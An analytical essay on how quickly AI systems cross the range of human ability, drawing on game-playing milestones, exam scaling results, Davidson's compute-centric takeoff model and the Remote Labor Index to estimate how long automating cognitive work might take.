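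Many of the dates are uncertain. The lower-level date for Go relies on informed guesses, because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The lower-level date for StarCraft comes from private conversations with people who write game-playing programs. For draughts, the upper-level date is that of the program Chinook's 1994 match against the world champion Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with cancer, and Chinook never beat him. For StarCraft, the upper-level date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who had finished about 13th in that year's professional circuit, so crossing the full range would have taken longer. But errors of a few years matter little because the crossings lasted decades.

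The choice of human levels matters a great deal for ImageNet, a contest in which a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. The lower level comes from five people, AI Impacts staff and their friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A program called AlexNet passed the median in 2012 with 84.7%, but not the best of the five. The upper level comes from one person who had practised on several hundred pictures and got 94.9% right. Nobody knows how well a talented person would do after years of training like that of top Go or chess players. MMLU has a similar weakness, since its upper level is based on 95th-percentile scores and guesses, and is well below what the best person in each subject would score.

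So the two fast crossings have the easiest endpoints. They are also the two that began after 2010, when deep learning was improving quickly and budgets were growing, and there are too few cases to separate these explanations. Go supports both. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs covered the last part of the range in six months, after taking decades to cover the earlier parts.

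Differences in the growth of compute may account for much of the rest. A commenter on Alexander's post explains that early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each additional move multiplied the work, so exponential growth in computer speed increased the depth only at a steady rate. If the hardware available to chess programs doubled in speed every two years, it improved by more than 7 OOMs during the 49 years. This is a rough guess about compute used while playing, so it isn't directly comparable to training compute, but it suggests that crossing the human range in chess took a large increase in compute as well as a long time.

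### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user of the social network X wrote that the drawing with the tiny gap between idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly because of youthful idealism, but pointed out that AI had covered it in less than 7% of its 75-year history. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on this question.

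Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, opened a discussion of this reply. He had long regarded the drawing as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being very wrong about how AI would develop. Another participant was puzzled, because the drawing was about the vast space above Einstein, and recent models had provided no evidence about that. Shlegeris apologised for a sloppy reading. Yudkowsky told him that he had nothing to take back, because the reply had indeed meant that Yudkowsky was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently an idiot to apparently Einstein. Yudkowsky still held his claim about possible minds.

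Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, about the time from GPT-3 to 2025. The 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 are under 4% of the 75 years. These shares are small partly because the 75 years include decades in which researchers had very little compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute of modern language models grew roughly a millionfold, or 6 OOMs, between 2014 and 2023. The 1.8 OOMs from GPT-3 to GPT-4 are 30% of that growth. The part of the human range that the two models cover therefore took up a substantial fraction of both the compute growth and the time in this period.

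How wrong Yudkowsky was also depends on how fast he expected progress to be. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had predicted that one AI system's abilities would jump suddenly over weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. A former MIRI employee recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Three years on a single exam is slow by that standard. Some participants replied that those forecasts were about much more advanced AI than anything available in 2025, so nobody could have tested them yet. Another thought that even if the rest of the way to Einstein took ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs, the curve would still be close to vertical.

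### Similar brains and learned knowledge

MMLU scores are almost no evidence about whether human brains are nearly alike, because they differ between people mainly according to what each person has studied. A student might score close to the crowdworkers in professional medicine before medical school and 87% at the end of it, with the same brain. The human scores also don't cover either end of Yudkowsky's range, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The crowdworkers could read the questions and were presumably ordinary adults, and a candidate at the 95th percentile is one in twenty, far less exceptional than Einstein.

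Models provide some support for the premise that small differences in design produce large differences in ability. Chinchilla closed more than half of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 with less than twice GPT-3's compute, mostly through changes to the training recipe that kept the same basic kind of model.

But models with similar designs can differ widely in training compute. The four first-generation Llama models have nearly the same design, yet the one that scored 63% took about 13 times the training compute of the one that scored near the crowdworker level. That gap in scores covers much of the human range on MMLU.

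*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an online essay, offers a comparison that makes the difference between brains and models clearer. Doubling a model's training compute seems a bigger change than moving a person from 5.4 to 6.4 SDs above the average. Yet the essay's author isn't sure that a doubling would take a language model from great physics professor to Einstein. Exam results give a reason for that doubt. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, doubling the compute adds only 0.36 SDs, and a full SD takes about seven times as much. People differ by an SD with brains of almost the same size. The human range can therefore be small in brain design and large in compute, at least for models trained as these were. (Greenblatt's rate comes from the middle of the range, and nobody has measured it near Einstein.)

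One participant in the 2025 discussion proposed an explanation consistent with Yudkowsky's drawing. Performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, so a system of mediocre intelligence can compensate with an enormous amount of knowledge. On this account, models crossed the human range more slowly than expected because they were mostly adding knowledge, which raises performance less than intelligence would. A small change to a brain could still separate an idiot from a genius.

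GPT-3 fits the description fairly well. It trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person well over a thousand years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. It also did better in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics, while someone who understood the subject would show the opposite pattern. MMLU can't measure how much of a score comes from knowledge, because remembered and reasoned answers earn the same mark. People need more than access to facts. On GPQA, skilled non-experts with full web access scored only about half as high as specialists.

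Others in the discussion doubted that intelligence and knowledge can be separated so neatly. In experiments, human infants outdo chimpanzees mainly at copying others, and much less at solving problems in general, so what looks like raw intelligence may consist largely of learned procedures. Another participant pointed out that people improve far more than programs do from a thousand games of chess or Go, which suggests that the programs lack something. Someone replied that developers have hardly tried to make programs learn from few games, since a program can easily play itself millions of times.

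### Steady progress and human text

Exams are better suited to testing the premise about steady progress, but they cover only part of the scale of ability. The smaller GPT-3 models differed greatly in how well they predicted text, but all of them scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. Because MMLU doesn't distinguish between systems at these lower levels of ability, it can't show whether AI progressed faster below the human range or within it.

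Within the human range, Llama 2's scores rose only about half as fast per OOM after the two smallest models. A participant in the 2025 discussion attributed slowdowns of this kind to the fact that language models learn by imitating human text. Text by ordinary people is easy to collect from the web, so models quickly reached something like ordinary human ability. Text that would teach a model to think like an exceptional person is much scarcer, so further gains require laborious work on the data. On this view, the slowdown would come from learning by imitation, and a different kind of AI might still move quickly through the human range.

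Another participant denied any slowdown, saying that broad measures, such as the length of tasks models can complete, had kept rising smoothly after GPT-4, if anything a little faster than before.

MMLU is weak evidence on whether imitating human text limits models, because its questions come from exams and textbooks, and the web is full of expert-level explanations of the same material. A model that only imitated good textbooks could reach the expert estimate. The drop in Llama 2's rate may also reflect the exam itself, as models run out of easy questions. GPQA is more informative, because its answers are hard to find on the web. Models went from GPT-4's 39% to above OpenAI's recruited experts in 18 months, with the help of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of resemblance to human text. If imitation did limit models on questions like these, developers soon overcame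 that limit.

Brundage reports two older objections that also concern this premise. Hanson argues that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. If so, there would be no single scale along which a system could steadily progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that rapidly growing complexity might limit AI as it limits people, which could explain why whales and elephants have larger brains than ours without being superintelligent. If that limit were at the level of human experts, exam scores should have bunched up there, but on GPQA Diamond models passed both groups of experts and kept improving. Hanson's objection is harder to dismiss, because o1 improved much more in physics than in biology or chemistry.

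### The lower human level outside exams

Exam scores may be a weak measure of general ability. Yudkowsky thinks models arguably reached the village idiot's level in 2024, but GPT-4 had come within 3.4 points of MMLU's expert estimate a year earlier. If his date and that estimate are both right, models had crossed almost all of the human range on the exam before they entered the human range of general ability. The 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would then measure progress on the exam rather than the progress in general ability he was writing about.

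Participants in the 2025 discussion disagreed about how models compared with humans. One thought that in many professions models could not yet work on their own as well as the least able members, even where they were better at most of the separate tasks, because they were unreliable and lost track of long projects. Therapy and tutoring, this participant thought, were probably exceptions. Another participant thought models were far below the village idiot in some important ways and far above Einstein in others.

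This unevenness is a problem for any argument that places minds on a line. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into one number, someone has to decide how much each goal and environment counts, and equally reasonable choices can rank the same systems very differently. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side. They argue that an AI's excellent result on one type of test, such as an IQ test, is therefore no evidence of broad ability, even if it would be for a person, and that a foolish mistake no human would make doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

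This argument weakens the case for using MMLU to test the village idiot argument, and it also weakens the village idiot argument itself. If a model can be above Einstein at one task and below the village idiot at another, there is no single moment when it passes either of them. The drawing that puts both on one scale might still be roughly right for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated, even if it isn't useful for AI.

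Alexander had considered a similar idea in 2017. Self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road, so on average they fell somewhere within the range of human drivers. He was surprised that such mixtures so often averaged out within the human range, if that range was really so small. One of his readers proposed that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which machines would win at once, or in political charm, which they would have lost in 2017.

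The same selection affects exams. Researchers have little use for a test on which every model already beats the experts, or one on which no model will score above chance for decades. MMLU appeared in 2020, just as the largest models began to score above chance, and developers stopped reporting it once the leading models all scored near the maximum. Tests chosen this way will tend to show models within or near the human range for a few years, however wide that range is in other kinds of work.

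## From exam scores to the automation of work

The tasks in an economy may vary far more in difficulty for AI than the questions in any exam, because researchers select exams to suit current models and nobody selects paid work that way. In his takeoff model, Davidson tries to express this wider range in terms of compute. The model also shows the assumptions needed to turn an exam result into a forecast about work.

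### Davidson's model

In the model, more effective compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI can do a larger share of cognitive work, and AI that does part of the research makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's summary, published by the foundation he worked for, Open Philanthropy, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

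"Software" is the efficiency gain over 2020 methods. The growth rates of the three factors, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), add up.

Davidson weights each cognitive task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if employers would profit from adapting their work to it and could finish adapting within a year. About half of the roughly $100 trillion world economy pays for labour, so AI that met this standard for 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% too low, because one success such as automated driving might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI would already be transforming the economy by then.

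The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all of these tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude, and he considers 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. In his central scenario, training AI to do 20% of the tasks would take 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods, and training it to do all of them would take 10^36.

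The feedback comes from a standard economic model of automation. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies total output by at least 1 / (1 − x), so automating half the tasks at least doubles output. AI can also do much more of its half than people did, but the tasks left to people then limit total output. Under Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, automating half the tasks multiplies output by at most eight.

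His simplest calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. Modelling investment more carefully lengthens it to about 12 years, and adding the feedback from automation shortens it to about five. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median takeoff was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

### The evidence for 4 OOMs

All the evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

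| Consideration | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AI that can do all tasks | upper limit only | 5 |
| Weakness of the best models in 2022 | lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Some tasks give feedback only after a long time | over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences in compute between domains | about 5 OOMs, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with compute within one domain | about 5 OOMs, at least 4 | 3 |
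| Brain size and ability across animals | about 3 OOMs, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability among people | 2–3 OOMs, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Exam results belong in the fifth row, improvement within one domain. Davidson estimated that GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. His "extremely rough sense" was that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. He cut the resulting 5 OOMs to 4 because newer scaling laws predicted more improvement for the same compute. He also noted that about 2 OOMs raised average scores on large collections of questions, including MMLU, by roughly 10% to 40%.

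In Go, the other example, an intermediate amateur is about 2,800 rating points below the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo, so crossing that range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. If the range starts just below professional level, crossing it takes 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

The examples gave about 4 orders of magnitude for language and 1 for Go, but the table has 5. Davidson raised the figure because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in every domain employers pay for. The table's figure is therefore mostly a judgement about how much broader work is than any single test.

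His evidence on differences between domains is more direct. In Finnveden's extrapolations from GPT-3, the easiest benchmark passed 90% about 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap to 3 OOMs for the newer scaling laws, then added 2 because researchers choose benchmarks of similar difficulty, while economic tasks vary more. Training methods also differ between domains. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took 4 OOMs more compute to train, because it learned by playing games instead of predicting text.

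The last row, by contrast, suggests a narrower gap. A presentation requires research, a plan, slides and a check for errors, and an AI that can only write slides may not be worth using. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, of which every job requires 90, and supposes that employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then do almost no paid work until it was close to being able to do all of it. The 20% and 100% levels would be close together in compute, even though the basic tasks differed widely in difficulty.

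The gap also depends on how hard full automation is. Davidson's best guess falls to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude if 10^30 FLOP would be enough for AI that can do everything, and rises to 5 or 6 if such AI would take 10^38 FLOP or more.

### Turning the distance into years

The argument from exams replaces most of that table with a single measurement. Step by step, it runs:

1. On exams, models need 2 to 3 OOMs more compute to go from a mediocre human score to an expert one.
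2. AI needs about the same increase to go from doing 20% of cognitive work to doing all of it.
3. Effective compute grows at a known rate.
4. Therefore AI will go from 20% to 100% in a few years.

The first premise is reasonable but selective, since the fits to MMLU scores range from 2.4 to 5.4 OOMs. It also obscures a difference in units, because the estimate of 2.7 OOMs from GPT-3 and GPT-4 is for physical compute, while the third premise is about effective compute.

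Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs. At that rate, a distance of 2.7 OOMs in physical compute takes 3.9 years to cover. Ho and colleagues' older study found that better methods make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. If so, they add about 0.45 OOMs a year, for a total of 1.15. It would be wrong to divide 2.7 by 1.15 and get 2.3 years, because only the growth rate includes better methods.

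When the gap and the growth rate are both measured in effective compute, the efficiency estimate hardly matters. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are 3.1 effective OOMs apart if methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, and 4.0 if they improve by a factor of 6. Effective compute grows by 1.15 OOMs a year in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so closing the gap takes 2.7 years either way. That is the time that passed between the two models. Converting the exam result to OOMs and back to years adds information only if compute now grows or methods now improve at a different pace than they did then.

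Davidson's gap is not tied to dates, so the time needed to cross it depends on the speed. The table below assumes a constant speed and no feedback from automation.

| Effective FLOP gap | 0.5 OOMs a year (Davidson, 2023) | 0.85 (slower compute growth) | 1.15 (methods 2.8× a year) | 1.5 (methods 6× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 4 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 OOMs | 6 years | 3.5 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
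| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 4.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 9.4 years | 7.0 years | 5.4 years |

At current rates, even the 4-OOM gap that is Davidson's best guess would take only about three years to cross, and an 8-OOM gap would take five to seven. The estimate of "a few years" therefore doesn't depend on the exam result being right. Davidson predicted slower progress largely because he was deliberately cautious about methods, assuming that efficiency would double every 2.5 years instead of every eight months.

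The current rates may not last, however. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90% interval), but some of that growth came from sources that will run out. Developers have been lengthening training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile. Leading companies have also been acquiring a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI says that once they hold much of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

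The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 0.40 OOMs a year. If growth in training compute slowed from 0.7 OOMs a year to that pace, and methods kept becoming 2.8 times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow by 0.85 OOMs a year, the rate in the table's second results column.

Davidson's calculation includes the same slowdown. The speed starts at 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to 0.4 when developers can no longer increase their share of the chips. A gap of 2 OOMs takes two to three years instead of four, because developers cover about half of it quickly by increasing their share. Short gaps therefore take disproportionately little time.

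### One exam and the whole of work

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and one of the reviewers whose comments appeared alongside Davidson's report objects to this kind of step. In the *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer calls the use of evidence from a single domain a conceptual mistake and rates its severity as "high". The relevant quantity for takeoff is the difference in training compute between the paid task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. The range of human skill at one activity is a different quantity, and it could be larger or smaller.

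The range could be larger because most of the people in it don't sell their skill. Only the very best Go players can make a living from the game, so the range from beginner to professional has no economic counterpart. Differences in motivation and practice also widen the range. MMLU has the same problem. No hospital would hire a physician with the medical knowledge of a Mechanical Turk worker, so the distance from those workers' 34.5% to the level at which someone can practise medicine is irrelevant to automating medicine.

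It could be smaller because activities differ widely in how hard they are for AI. As the reviewer notes, AI had passed the whole human range in many domains before it entered that range in others. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but it tests all of them with short multiple-choice questions. None of these requires a model to find out what a client wants, use unfamiliar software or notice a mistake in work it did days earlier.

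The reviewer proposes picturing work as a landscape, an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec that Davidson's full report also uses. Each patch of ground is a task. Its area represents the size of the market, and its height represents the compute AI needs to compete with people who do the task for a living. As AI improves, rising water covers more of the land. The gap is the difference in height between the lowest and highest ground in the whole landscape, while an exam measures the slope of one hill.

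On this view, most of Davidson's evidence gives minimum values for the gap, so the right way to combine them is to take the largest. Davidson appeared to average them. The reviewer also thinks some of them may add up. If language tasks alone span 4 OOMs, and tasks learned by trial and error require another 4, the full range of tasks could span more than 8.

Scott Alexander, in his review of Davidson's report, also thought the gap was wider than the roughly 2 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because those models seemed to differ less in ability than AIs at the start and end of takeoff would. But the 2 OOMs are physical compute, while Davidson measures the gap in effective compute, and by that measure the two models are probably 3 to 4 OOMs apart. If Alexander is right, the minimum gap is therefore close to Davidson's best guess, and the smaller values in Davidson's range are unlikely.

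The best defense of exams is that they measure one part of the distance better than anything else does, because there are scores for people and models on the same questions. The comparisons with chimpanzees and brain size require guesses about how well animals would do office work, and Davidson's estimate from GPT-2 and GPT-3 relied on his impression of the two models. Davidson also thought that language tasks made up most of cognitive work, and that evidence from language models was therefore less narrow than evidence from Go.

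This reply works if the exam result is one term in a sum. If AI needs 2 OOMs to go from the least to the most skilled paid work within any one occupation, and enters the last occupation 4 OOMs after the first, the full range of paid work spans 6 OOMs. (Davidson's gap would be somewhat shorter, because it starts when AI can already do 20% of the work.) Exams help estimate the 2 OOMs within an occupation but provide almost no information about the 4 between occupations. The second premise of the argument from exams in effect assumes that the gap between occupations is close to zero.

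### The Remote Labor Index

Later results allow a partial test. If exams and work spanned the same range of training compute, models at expert level on MMLU should have been able to do much professional work. GPT-4 nearly reached that level in March 2023, and open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which human judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. The projects cover eight fields, including architecture, graphic design and video animation, according to *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a brief from the Chinese technology news site DoNews.

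| Date | Best reported score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 16.1% |
| November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The low score in 2025 is strong evidence against the second premise. More than two and a half years after a model had almost reached the top of the range on MMLU, the best agent was still near the bottom on these projects. The 41.3% score came 3.7 years after GPT-4. If effective compute grew by 1.15 to 1.5 OOMs a year over that period, it increased by 4.2 to 5.4 OOMs, which is more than the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at either rate. The extra effective compute needed for these projects, beyond what MMLU required, seems to be larger than most of the increase that took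 models up the MMLU range.

The rise since then fits the other part of the reviewer's view, that once AI enters a domain, it can quickly cross the range within it. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% took just over a year, or 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs at the same rates. The 2.5% did not mean that the automation of such work was decades away.

These conversions are rough because Ho and colleagues estimated the rates from loss and benchmark scores, whereas freelance projects may depend more on skills that developers have only recently trained models for, such as using design software and working for hours without supervision. A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of cognitive work. Remote freelancing leaves out jobs that require knowing an organisation from the inside, and the index covers only a small part of freelancing. On the other hand, the scale is harsher than an exam's. Two equally good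 professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so a score of 50% could already mean parity.

Software shows a similar difference between passing a test and doing a job. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. All the changes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR adds that human feedback or better prompting might narrow the gap, so the result is a reason not to read benchmark scores too literally rather than evidence of a fixed limit on the agents' ability.

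### When AI does the research

How long takeoff lasts depends on more than the size of the gap, because AI speeds up AI research as the gap is crossed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive work in general, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the work in AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The speedup grows as AI takes over more tasks, and in his simulations it shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5 overall.

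Automation saves the most time near the end of the gap. Suppose effective compute would grow by 1 OOM a year without help from AI, and that automation multiplies this speed by 1.3 during the first OOM of a 4-OOM gap, then by 1.8, 3 and 6 during the next three. (The 3 and 6 are invented.) The four OOMs take about nine, seven, four and two months, or 22 months in all instead of 48. Someone who extrapolated from the first OOM alone would expect all four to take about three years.

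Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of the methods doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If each doubling of the total research ever done yields r doublings of efficiency, then

time per OOM ∝ efficiency^(1/r − 1)

Davidson's fit to past data gives an r of about 1.25. At that value, each tenfold gain in efficiency would take 63% as long as the one before, and four in a row would take only 2.3 times as long as the first alone. If r were 0.8, each gain would take 1.8 times as long as the one before, and four would take nearly 12 times as long as the first. Davidson considers the spending data behind his estimate shaky, so the evidence hardly rules out either case.

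The calculation also leaves out the compute that researchers, human or not, need to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson's full model includes this bottleneck. Much of the growth in effective compute also comes from buying more chips. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve but didn't change the growth of physical compute, effective compute would grow only about 40% faster, by 1.6 OOMs a year instead of 1.15. A 4-OOM gap would then take 2.5 years to close instead of 3.5.

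AI seems to be making researchers more productive, though nobody knows by how much. METR (2026) cites two estimates based on researchers' own reports, about 4 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and about 2 times in METR's own work, both with strong caveats. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that individual researchers' productivity at Anthropic has probably more than doubled, because they merge eight times as much code a day as before AI.

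Progress has sped up too, but that alone doesn't show that AI research is the reason. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, a new method that people developed. Davidson's reviewer had warned that some trick for making models reason in steps might bring full automation within a few years, and that effective compute would be a poor measure of it.

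The same doubt applies to the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026. thezvi observes that loss had barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. If gw is right that the company then applied a two-year backlog of ordinary human research at once, the fall is not evidence of feedback from AI. With such feedback, progress should keep accelerating after the backlog is gone.
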